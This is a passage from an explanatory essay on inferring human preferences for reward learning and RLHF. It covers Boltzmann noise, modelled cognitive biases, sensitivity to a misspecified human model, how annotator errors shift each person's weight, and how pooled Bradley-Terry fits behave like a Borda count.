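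Seven real users then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The fitted β helped with the demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by adding slippery controls. It made little difference for the comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere, but the result suggests that β depends on the task as well as the person.

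### When the designer knows the bias

Besides random slips, people make some errors that follow a pattern a designer can write down. Evans and colleagues did this for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, but thirty days later they change their mind and take the $100.

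In one of Evans and colleagues' simulations, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, but passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead because she had not foreseen how tempting it would be up close. Over three trips with different routes, the observed person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model that allows only for random noise infers a preference for doughnuts. Their model, which also allows for this kind of temptation, gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. The three trips therefore leave the preference uncertain, even though the model includes the right bias.

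Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of such behaviour on a scale from 1 to 3. The participants had seen two earlier trips that suggested the diner liked the café, and they rated giving in to temptation highest. This agreement with the model shows that it explains behaviour much as people do, but both could still be wrong about a real diner.

If the model of the bias is right, errors can even make preferences easier to infer. An observer who knows a walker's β can infer how strong her preference is from how often she slips, but not if she never slips. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that in some cases perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely.

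They then simulated several biases in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. Every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which an observer with the correct model learned more from a biased person than from a rational one. In prospect bias, people weigh gains and losses unevenly.

A driving simulation by Chan and colleagues shows how this can happen. Each simulated driver had one of four rewards, which differed in the weight they gave to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if their reward gave enough weight to speed, and otherwise merged. This gave the observer about enough information to narrow four equally likely rewards down to two.

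But this works only if the observer knows about the short planning horizon. When Chan and colleagues used a Boltzmann model for people with other biases, the inferences could be worse than just keeping the prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. Under the Boltzmann model, this is evidence that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than assuming Boltzmann noise.

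### Learning the bias from data

A designer who doesn't know the bias could try to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner and then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This excludes some strange planners, but it can't distinguish somebody who maximises a reward from somebody who minimises its negative, because the two behave identically. So they also assumed either that they knew the person's reward in some tasks or that the person was close to optimal.

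They tested 12 simulated demonstrators in 14 × 14 grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, with and without random noise. For each method they had 8,000 demonstrations. When some rewards were known, they used 7,000 of these to train the planner and inferred rewards for the other 1,000. They measured how much of the maximum reward a machine would collect if it acted on what it had inferred:

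| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 79.7% |
| Assume optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. The method that assumed nothing about the demonstrator's competence found rewards that were almost worthless. Yet when the researchers kept the rewards but moved the walls, it predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves with 72% accuracy, compared with 62% for the method that learned from known rewards. A designer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have ended up with the almost worthless rewards.

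Shah and colleagues were disappointed with their approach because the network approximated exact planning poorly. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact planner also did better with every biased demonstrator whose choices contained no random noise, even though it assumed the demonstrators were rational. But it fell below 50% for four of the six noisy demonstrators, while the network never fell below 79%. The network's inaccuracy was therefore worth accepting mainly when choices were noisy, as people's usually are.

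### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No designer will have a perfect model of a person, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives one discouraging answer and one encouraging one.

The discouraging answer applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observations and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions the designer happened to observe, and real people have no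 reason to deviate in just those places.

The encouraging answer requires an assumption that excludes such constructions. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. (The technical condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters.) Hong and colleagues then prove that

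expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. For the walker with β = 1, this sharpness is the probability of the dry path times the probability of the muddy one. It is 0.16 if she takes the dry path 80% of the time and about 0.01 if she takes it 99% of the time, so the guarantee is weaker when people choose more consistently.

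In simulations with three grids and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the assumed model of human behaviour went with small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game, many of whom crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these recordings. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred landing site shrank.

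These results support work on better models, but designers can't use the bound to check their current model, because it compares the model with the person at the person's true reward, which is unknown. They can't rely on accurate predictions instead, as Shah and colleagues found with their most accurate predictor. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the correct model would identify a single reward, which sets aside the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong studied.

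### A separate β for each comparison

In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed setting β separately for each comparison in the training data for a language model. Another language model acts as a judge. It reads the prompt, the two answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The formula for β is then

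β = σ(k × (θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k determines how abruptly β falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 gets a β of 0.002, so the reward model almost ignores it.

One of their examples is the Linda problem. People read a description of a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and a feminist. Most choose the second, which can't be more probable than the first. Suppose three out of four annotators make this mistake. With one β for everybody, the best fit puts the wrong answer ahead by ln 3 / β, which is 1.1 points if β is 1 and 11 points if β is 0.1. No positive value of β puts the right answer ahead. If the wrong choices have a β of 0.002 and the right one 0.998, the right answer leads by more than five points.

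The experiments followed the same pattern. Horter and colleagues took questions from two collections on cognitive bias and created artificial preference data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. On the larger collection, which covers 29 biases, the language model answered 42.4% of questions correctly before training. This fell to about 2% after training with a fixed β, whatever its value, but rose to 67.6% with a separate β for each comparison. On the smaller collection, the model scored about 10% after training with a fixed β and 49.2% with separate ones, though the test set had only 21 questions. The benefit disappeared when β depended only on the question and not on the person's choice, as the calculation above suggests.

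The method depends on the judge's ability to recognise bias. For biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with training on a fixed β. For the four biases where it was right less than 55% of the time, the share barely rose. The judge's scores were consistently the wrong way round for some biases, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the scores. They also chose θ and k using questions with known answers. The method therefore still relies on normative assumptions, which enter through the judge and the labels.

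Questions like the Linda problem have a correct answer regardless of what anyone wants, but whether to prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow does not. A judge that marks that preference as a bias is therefore making a value judgment. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that a language model risks being paternalistic when it overrides what people say, which raises the separate issue of whether a system should correct mistakes at all. Their annotators were simulated, so the experiments do not show how well a judge would separate bias from unusual taste in real people.

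### Assume, learn or ask

A designer can assume a model of how people choose, learn one from tasks with known goals, or ask people what they meant. Assuming a model is easiest because it needs no extra data. But if the model attributes the wrong kind of bias to people, the inferred reward can be worse than a guess, and the designer may not notice because the model still predicts behaviour well.

Learning from known goals replaces part of the assumption with evidence. The designer might ask the walker to get as little mud on her shoes as possible on her way to the station each day for a week, then count how often she fails. This takes time, and it works only if she really adopts the goal, a limitation that Ghosal and colleagues admit applies to their own calibration. The designer also has to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing her own goals. Shah and colleagues call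 this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

The designer could also ask the walker whether the two muddy walks were mistakes, and she may well know. But her answer is another action, so the theorem applies to it too, and the designer has to assume that she can report her own preferences accurately. Mindermann and Armstrong cite experiments that cast doubt on this assumption. In one, the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. In another, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for one side.

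Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly for this reason. If they had asked real people for their rewards and misjudged which biases affected the answers, they would have checked their inferences against the wrong rewards without knowing it.

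## How errors change each person's weight

When a system serves only one person, that person's errors can at worst lead the designer to infer the wrong reward. When it serves several people, their errors also change how much each of them counts. Under the Boltzmann formula, some methods of inference give the most weight to the people who err most, while others give them the least. Nobody seems to have stated in print that those who err most can get the most weight.

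### When the designer assumes too much error

Dina picks 22 degrees over 20 in 73% of her choices, and Emil picks 20 over 22 in 73% of his. A designer who fits a separate reward to each of them, with β = 1 for both, infers that each prefers their usual choice by one point, so the two preferences cancel out.

Suppose the designer thinks Emil is careless and assumes β = 0.25 for him. A careless person who still picks 20 degrees 73% of the time must prefer it strongly, so his inferred preference is ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 0.25, or about four points. Dina's preference is still one point in the other direction. When the designer adds the two rewards, 20 degrees wins by about three points.

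Choices reveal only the product of β and reward, so the two records can't show whether the designer is right about Emil. In general,

inferred preference = (true β / assumed β) × true preference

The fraction is the weight that each point of a person's true preference gets in the sum. If Emil's true β is 0.25, the fraction is 1 and he feels four points' worth of preference. If his true β is 1, he counts four times as much as he should. Real errors lower the fraction by lowering the true β, and only the errors that the designer assumes can raise it.

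This mistake is easy to make. Ghosal and colleagues' test with users suggested that β depends on the task, so if the designer measured Emil's β while he struggled with a difficult interface, the estimate would be too low for a simple dial.

The same assumption has the opposite effect if the designer fits one reward function to both people and only lets β differ between them. The slope of the log-likelihood then determines how hard each answer pulls on the shared reward:

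pull of an answer = β × (1 if the person chose A, or 0 if not, − predicted probability of A)

With β = 0.25, Emil's answers affect the fit much less than Dina's. If each of them answers a hundred questions and the designer fits a single reward to all the answers, the best fit puts Dina's choice, 22 degrees, ahead by 0.67 points. If the designer instead fits a separate reward for each person and adds the two, Emil's choice wins by three points, even though the answers and the assumptions about β are the same.

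### Counting in just noticeable differences

The published result closest to the claim goes against it. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) takes up the economist Francis Edgeworth's proposal for comparing different people's utilities. A person's just noticeable difference is the smallest difference they can perceive. The paper shows that a weak condition on society's preferences requires society to maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of their just noticeable difference, so people with finer perception count for more.

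The abstract of a later version, *Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2017), describes the weights as proportional to the just noticeable differences, which sounds like the reverse of the 2016 wording. It also describes these differences as a common unit of measure, as does the abstract of the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2019. If they are the unit, a preference counts for as many units as it contains, which agrees with the earlier wording.

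A Boltzmann-rational person has no sharp limit of perception, but 1/β plays a similar role. It is the gap in reward at which the person picks the better option 73% of the time. This gap is half a point for Ana, whose β was 2, and two points for Ben, whose β was 0.5. A one-point preference is therefore two of these units for Ana and half a unit for Ben. A designer who fits separate rewards to them and assumes β = 1 for both would infer these same numbers, and so would be using Edgeworth's unit, probably without meaning to. Ana would then count four times as much as Ben.

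Whether Ben should count for less depends partly on why he makes errors. Edgeworth's unit has some appeal if he can barely feel the difference between 20 and 22 degrees, but much less if he feels it as strongly as Ana and makes errors because he sets the dial in a hurry.

### Noise in a finite record

So far, the designer has known exactly how often each person picks each option. A real record is finite, so chance affects the estimates. If somebody makes n choices between two options and the designer knows their β, the standard error of the inferred preference is approximately

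standard error = 1 / (β × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

where p is the probability of picking the better option. With 100 choices and a true preference of one point, the standard error is about 0.16 for a person with β = 3 and 0.81 for a person with β = 0.25. The erratic person's estimate could easily come out at two points, or at zero.

When the designer adds people's rewards, he or she adds these errors too. With nine people at β = 3 and one at β = 0.25, the erratic person produces about three-quarters of the variance of the sum.

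This can change the decision. Suppose two careful people (β = 3) each prefer A by one point, and an erratic person (β = 0.25) prefers B by one point. The true sum favours A by one point, but the estimated sum has about a 12% chance of favouring B. If all three people were careful, it would almost never favour B.

On average, though, the erratic person has no extra weight, because the noise is as likely to exaggerate what he wants as to understate it. Reversing anyone's one-point preference, including his, moves the expected sum by two points. His errors determine the random part of the result, but he can't use them to get the outcome he wants.

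The preferences of very consistent people are also hard to estimate. The estimate of a one-point preference is most precise at a β of about 2.4 and gets less precise above that. At β = 5, a person has about an even chance of making a hundred choices without an error. The maximum-likelihood estimate from an error-free record is infinite, so it would outweigh everyone else's in a sum. A cap or a prior keeps the estimate finite, but then determines how much that person counts.

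### When mistakes produce more data

Some mistakes lengthen the record of a person's behaviour. Suppose ten people cross a park and can choose the path or the grass at each step. Nine prefer the path, choose it four times out of five, and cross in five steps. The tenth prefers the grass and chooses the path only one time in five, but he gets lost and takes 50 steps.

The lost man took 50 of the 95 recorded steps. In total, 46 steps are on the path and 49 are on the grass, so a designer who fits one reward to all the steps, with β = 1, concludes that people slightly prefer the grass, by 0.06 points. If the lost man had also crossed in five steps, 37 of 50 steps would have been on the path, and the designer would have concluded that people prefer the path by 1.05 points.

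His taste for grass is real, and he follows it as consistently as the others follow theirs. He has more influence only because he doesn't know the way. The designer can prevent this by dividing each person's contribution by the number of steps they took.

Comparisons raise the same problem, because the usual objective in the survey of RLHF by Liu and colleagues is an average over comparisons, not over people. Somebody who answers twice as many questions therefore counts twice as much. Hasty annotators may well answer more questions, which would increase their weight, but if haste also makes them careless, their errors would reduce it. In the example of Ana and Ben, Ben would have to answer about 311 questions to balance Ana's 100.

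### Choosing whom to ask

A designer who can choose whom to question may have good reason to choose people who make mistakes. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that learns one reward function from several people, called teachers. The system is given each teacher's β. Before every question, it calculates how accurate its estimate of the reward function would be, on average, after each teacher's answer, and it asks the teacher whose answer would make the estimate most accurate.

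The best teacher depends on what the system still needs to learn. If it doesn't know whether A is one point better or one point worse than B, an answer from a teacher with β = 10 is almost certainly right, whereas an answer from a teacher with β = 1 has a 27% chance of being wrong. But if the system knows that A is better and doesn't know whether the gap is 0.5 or 1.5 points, the teacher with β = 10 will pick A more than 99% of the time either way, so the answer reveals almost nothing. The teacher with β = 1 will pick A 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 82% of the time if it is 1.5. Because this teacher's error rate depends noticeably on the gap, their answers give more information about its size. Chan and colleagues found a similar effect for individuals whose bias the observer knows.

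Barnett and colleagues prove that the system's beliefs converge on the true reward if it keeps asking random questions of teachers whose β is positive and finite.

They also ran a simulation with 21 teachers, whose values of β were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The system had to learn how much weight to give a restaurant's cleanliness, its spiciness and whether it is vegan-friendly. The simulation was run 100 times with different true weights, using 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants each time. Selecting teachers by the expected accuracy of the result worked better than always asking the most rational teacher, choosing teachers at random, or always asking one with β = 1. The system started with high-β teachers and moved to lower values as its beliefs became more certain.

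All these teachers shared one reward function, and Barnett and colleagues leave differences in taste to future work. If tastes differ, choosing teachers because they make mistakes also gives those teachers more influence over the result. Suppose a careful teacher (β = 3) prefers restaurant A by three points and an erratic teacher (β = 0.8) prefers restaurant B by three points. The designer knows both values of β and fits one reward function to all the answers. If each teacher answers 100 questions, the fitted function rates A 0.60 points above B. If the careful teacher answers 20 and the erratic one 180, it rates B 0.44 points above A.

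A system that started with the careful teacher would have some reason to drift towards this second allocation. The careful teacher would pick A nearly every time, so the system's estimate of the gap would soon be large, and for a gap of three points the most informative β is about 0.8. The drift would partly correct itself, because the erratic teacher's answers would bring the estimate back towards zero. It would then be unclear again which restaurant is better, and the system would return to the careful teacher.

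### When careful people outvote a majority

In a pooled fit, the designer fits one reward function to everyone's answers as if a single person had given them. Errors usually lower a person's weight in this fit. Suppose one careful person, with β = 3, prefers A by one point, and two more error-prone people, with β = 0.5, prefer B by one point. They all answer the same number of questions. The careful person picks A 95% of the time and the other two each pick it 38% of the time, so A gets 57% of all the answers. If the designer assumes β = 1, they infer that A is better by 0.28 points, although two of the three people prefer B.

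If all three had the same β, whether 3 or 0.5, B would win. The two careless people lose because their slips look like votes for A. In such a fit, a person's influence depends on how far their choices are from an even split. The careful person is 45 percentage points away from it and each careless person only 12, so it would take four careless people to outvote one careful one. (A pooled fit can also go against a majority when nobody makes mistakes, for other reasons.)

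Differences of this kind seem realistic. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which simulates crowds of annotators, cites an earlier study of human feedback with error rates between 12% and 37%. At those rates, the most accurate annotator would have 2.9 times the influence of the least accurate, if both answered the same number of questions. But error rates also depend on how close the options are, so an annotator who gets difficult comparisons may seem careless and have less influence for that reason alone.

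### Auditing a person's weight

A designer can measure a person's weight without a theory of where it comes from, by reversing that person's preferences and seeing how much the result changes:

1. Run the whole method and record the inferred reward.
2. Reverse one person's preferences, but keep their β and the length of their record the same.
3. Run the whole method again, including any step that estimates β or decides whom to ask.
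4. Record how far the inferred reward has moved.

With comparisons, the designer can do step 2 just by swapping every answer the person gave. The swap is exact under the Bradley-Terry model, in which somebody with the opposite preference and the same β picks A as often as the original person picks B. If the method selects its questions as it goes along, the second run may include new questions, and the designer has to simulate the answers to them.

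The next table gives the results for the people in the examples above. Only the two numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Change from reversing a more careful person | Change from reversing a more error-prone person |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards, correct β for each | 2 | 2 on average |
| Separate rewards, β = 1 for both Ana and Ben | 4 | 1 |
| Separate rewards, β = 1 for Dina and 0.25 for Emil | 2 | 8 |
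| One reward for all steps in the park, one man lost | 0.13 | 1.45 |
| One reward for two teachers, 100 questions each | 3.60 | 2.40 |
| One reward for two teachers, 20 and 180 questions | 2.56 | 3.44 |
| Pooled fit, one careful person and two careless ones | 1.29 | 0.34 |

The more error-prone person has more weight in three of the seven rows. In Emil's case, the error exists only in the designer's assumption.

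The audit does not detect sampling noise, so the first row looks harmless. To find this noise, the designer can resample each person's answers, refit the reward to each new sample and see whose answers cause most of the variation in the reward.

Demonstrations are harder to audit than comparisons, because swapping the steps of a walk through a park doesn't reverse the preferences behind it. The designer has to simulate a person with the opposite reward, which again requires a model of how that person chooses. The simulated person also has to be as lost as the original, or the audit would miss the effect it is meant to detect. Refitting the model once for each of thousands of annotators would take a lot of computation, so a designer might audit a random sample or reverse the preferences of a whole group at once.

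An audit also needs records of who gave which answer. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares different pools of annotators, notes that few preference datasets have several annotators per item and record each annotator's labels separately. In PRISM, each conversation belongs to one participant, so a designer can reverse one participant's answers but can't check whether two participants disagree about the same item.

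In step 4, it is better to record the change in the rewards themselves, because a designer who checked only the final ranking could conclude that nobody had much weight. *Whose Gold?* found that two pools of annotators could disagree substantially about individual items and still produce the same ranking of six AI models. With ten models, the same disturbance changed the ranking with a probability of 0.86. *STABLEVAL* (2026) simulated pools in which up to 40% of annotators were adversarial, and found that the error in majority-vote scores rose sharply while the accuracy of the rankings stayed above 98.8%.

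### Estimating reliability for each person

Several methods estimate how reliable each annotator is instead of giving everyone the same β. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes two of them, CrowdBT and a heterogeneous version of the Bradley-Terry model. The second uses the same scores for everyone but a separate β for each person.

The computer estimates the scores and everyone's β together. The more closely a person's answers match the shared scores, the higher their β. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) applies a similar idea to demonstrations.

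*Relatively Rational* also estimates utilities and β together. Choices alone still don't fix the overall scale, so it can identify only the ratios between people's values of β. These ratios are enough to stop the designer from treating Emil as four times as careless as Dina without evidence. But the method works only if everybody has the same utilities. When they don't, it can count disagreement as carelessness.

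Suppose the careful person who prefers A and the two careless people who prefer B agree on many other questions, and the designer has correctly estimated each person's β from those. If the designer uses these values to fit one reward to their choices between A and B, A's lead grows from 0.28 to 0.68. It then takes 23 careless people to outvote the careful one, up from four with the pooled fit. The three people want different things, and the careless ones are not wrong to prefer B. Trusting the careful person this much would make sense if there were one right answer, since their choices would be better evidence of it.

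Most of the evidence for these methods concerns questions that have a right answer. The Dawid–Skene method estimates annotators' error rates and the true labels together, and in *STABLEVAL*'s simulations it had the lowest error when some annotators were adversarial. Even for such questions, estimating reliability isn't always worthwhile. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* studies experts whose choices are partly random and finds that a simple majority vote is the most robust rule when their rationality falls below a threshold.

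*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates β from information about the annotator, such as age or gender. It splits β into a known baseline and a learned adjustment. The baseline fixes the overall scale, which *Relatively Rational* had to leave undetermined. Fitting the reward and the adjustment together is difficult, but each is easy to fit while the other is held constant, so the algorithm alternates between them.

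This model treats annotators with the same recorded characteristics as equally reliable. A careful member of a careless group therefore gets too low a β, which reduces that person's weight in a shared reward. Liu, Lu and Sun also allow β to be negative, to represent annotators who tend to prefer the worse answer. If a group has the opposite taste, the model may fit its choices with a negative β. Each time the group chooses B over A, that choice then raises the reward of A.

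Liu, Lu and Sun also calculate confidence intervals for the inferred rewards, which show how uncertain the estimates are because of sampling noise. A system that generates several answers can then pick the one whose reward has the highest lower bound, instead of the one with the highest estimate. This favours answers whose rewards are less uncertain.

### Estimating each person's rating scale

Annotators also differ in how they use rating scales. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give most answers between 40 and 60 while another uses the whole range. If a designer averages the raw scores, the second person has more influence, even if both feel equally strongly.

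Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after the reward model has finished training. The method fits a straight line for each annotator that converts the model's reward into the score that person would give. The slope shows how much of the scale the person uses, and the offset is the score they would give an answer with a reward of zero. Since many annotators rate only a few answers, the method moves each person's estimate towards the average:

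new estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here V is the sampling variance of the person's own estimate and τ² is the variance of the true values across people. The noisier a person's record, the closer their estimate moves to the average.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants. Predictions of held-out scores had a typical error of 25.52 points with one line for everybody. Using a separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.73, and adding the adjustment towards the average reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% lower than with the single line. But with reward models trained to score coherence, the method made predictions worse for two of three base models in the Llama family.

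The method does not change which answer wins. As long as a person's slope is positive, their line keeps the answers in the same order, so the model ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly with or without the adjustment. The method also leaves the shared reward model unchanged, so anyone who had too much weight in it still does.

Raj also checked whether demographic information could replace individual estimates. Of six characteristics, including age, education and region, only gender had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained about 1.8% of the variation in one of the two parameters. These parameters describe how people use a rating scale and do not measure β, but the result casts some doubt on estimating an annotator's reliability from their demographic group.

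The same kind of averaging could reduce the noise in a sum of separate rewards, but it would give less weight to people whose preferences are estimated less precisely. Suppose people's true preferences have a variance of 1, and take the two standard errors from before. The careful person's estimate keeps 98% of its own value, and the erratic person's keeps 61%. This reduces the standard error of the erratic person's contribution from 0.81 to 0.49, but a change in what they want also moves the sum by only about 61% as much.

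*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) limits extreme estimates in another way. It presents a dataset in which clinicians rated possible answers to questions about mental healthcare. Its model gives each clinician an offset and a slope but bounds both, so it can't fit contradictory ratings by making one parameter extreme. The answer that the question's creator preferred always ranked in the top three with this model, but sometimes ranked last of the five with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

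### Which effects each method removes

None of these methods deals with all five effects, but two simpler measures deal with some of the effects they miss. One is to give every person the same total weight in the fit, however many answers they gave. The other is to fit a separate reward to each person, using a β measured elsewhere.

| Method | Wrongly assumed β | Sampling noise | Longer records | Choice of whom to ask | Advantage of careful people in a pooled fit |
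|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One β per person, shared reward (CrowdBT, *Relatively Rational*) | Removes it if people want the same things | Reduces it | No effect | No effect | Can make it worse |
| β from personal characteristics (Liu, Lu and Sun) | Reduces it for groups, not for individuals | Measures it | No effect | No effect | Can make it worse |
| Rating scale per person, moved towards the average (Raj) | No effect | Reduces it in predicted scores | No effect | No effect | No effect |
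| Same total weight for every person | No effect | No effect | Removes it | Removes the effect of extra questions | No effect |
| Separate rewards with independently measured β | Removes it if the measurement is right | Leaves it in the sum | Removes it | Removes the effect of extra questions | Removes it |

Fitting a separate reward for each person with a measured β removes the most distortion from people's weights, but it is also the most demanding method. The designer needs enough answers from every person to fit their reward, and has to measure each person's β on tasks where their goal is known. Any error in that measurement directly changes the person's weight.

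## Fitting one reward to people who disagree

Suppose ten people each cross the walker's park once, and each takes the path they prefer. Eight take the dry path, and two take the muddy path because it is shorter. A designer who pools the ten walks has the same record as before, eight dry and two muddy, so with β = 1 the best fit again puts the dry path ahead by 1.39 points. The Boltzmann model treats the two muddy walks as mistakes, so the fitted reward describes a single person who prefers the dry path and errs one time in five, which is true of none of the ten. A machine that maximises this reward sends all ten people along the dry path.

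*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. In most RLHF data, the identity of the person answering is hidden context. The standard they had in mind is also hidden context if some people judged politeness and others accuracy. The reward model has to give each option a single score, so it has to combine the contexts somehow.

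### A Borda count that nobody chose

With two options, the pooled fit gives the higher reward to the one most people prefer. With three or more, its ranking exactly matches that of the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this, assuming that the designer has unlimited data, draws the pairs of options to compare at random with equal probability, and lets each option's reward take any value.

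The main idea of the proof is short. At the best fit, raising or lowering the score of an option no longer makes the answers more probable. For each option a, this means that

sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) over all rivals c = sum of p(a, c) over all rivals c

where r is the fitted reward and p(a, c) is the share of people who prefer a to c. The left-hand side is the total of the win rates that the model predicts for a, and the right-hand side is the total of its real win rates. Now take two options, a and b. If a has the higher reward, the model predicts that it beats every third option more often than b does, and that it beats b more than half the time. Its predicted total is therefore higher, and so is its real total, because the two are equal. The same argument works in the other direction, so the option with the higher real total always has the higher reward.

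Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone answers without error, and the designer asks about all pairs equally often. A wins 60% of the answers against both B and C, for a total of 1.2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a total of 1.4. C wins 40% against A and 0% against B, for a total of 0.4. B has the highest total, so it gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each of the other options. The fit treats everyone alike, so it passes the anonymity test, but it fails the test of majority agreement.

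With β = 1, the best fit puts B 0.31 points above A and 1.55 points above C. It gets all three comparisons wrong:

| Comparison | Share of real answers | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Two differences in reward must account for three win rates, and no two values fit all three exactly. The best fit reverses the result between A and B.

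If the designer removes C, A wins by 0.41 points. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, so the choice of options to compare has determined the winner. The winner also depends on how often people compare each pair. A and B tie if people compare them twice as often as each of the other pairs, and A wins if they compare them more often than that. In RLHF, the options are usually answers from a language model, and the developer decides which of them people see.

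A group that discussed the matter might settle on B, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of people rank A last. But a designer who fits a Bradley-Terry model has not weighed this argument, and may not know that the method favours compromise options over majority winners.

### When the ranking matches average utility

One can also defend the Borda count as an estimate of average utility. If each person values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their third at 0, the average utilities are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, the same as the totals above. But if the 60% who put A first think B is barely better than C, and value B at only 0.1, B's average falls to 0.86 and A has the highest, even though everyone's answers are the same as before.

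The Borda count uses only an option's position in each person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it averages the share of options each person ranks lower, so a very strong preference can count for little more than a mild one. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. A minority of its users care a great deal about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, while the rest would rather read about something else.

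Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and each lose 1 point from reading about the grant, while the 20% with low incomes each gain 10. The information is then worth 1.2 points on average. But 80% of the answers favour leaving it out, so the pooled fit puts it 1.39 points below the alternative, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4 and leaving it out would maximise average utility. The comparisons are identical in the two cases, so no method that uses only these comparisons can be right in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons don't always determine which option has the higher average utility.

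They also prove that the pooled fit does rank options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. (The distribution must also meet a mild condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy.) The students violate this assumption, because their views of the grant depend on their income and vary far more than their views of most other topics would.

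### Learning a range of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model learn a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. In one version, the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model predicts

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In another version, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution indicates that people may disagree about that option. Both versions treat the scores of a and b as independent draws, even though the same person judges both.

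The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with a chatbot. In half the data, people had chosen the more helpful of two answers, and in the other half the less harmful one. When a reward model is trained on both halves, its input doesn't include which standard applied to each comparison. The researchers then tested the reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to obtain harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

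| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Matches people's choice of the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same model, judged by the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
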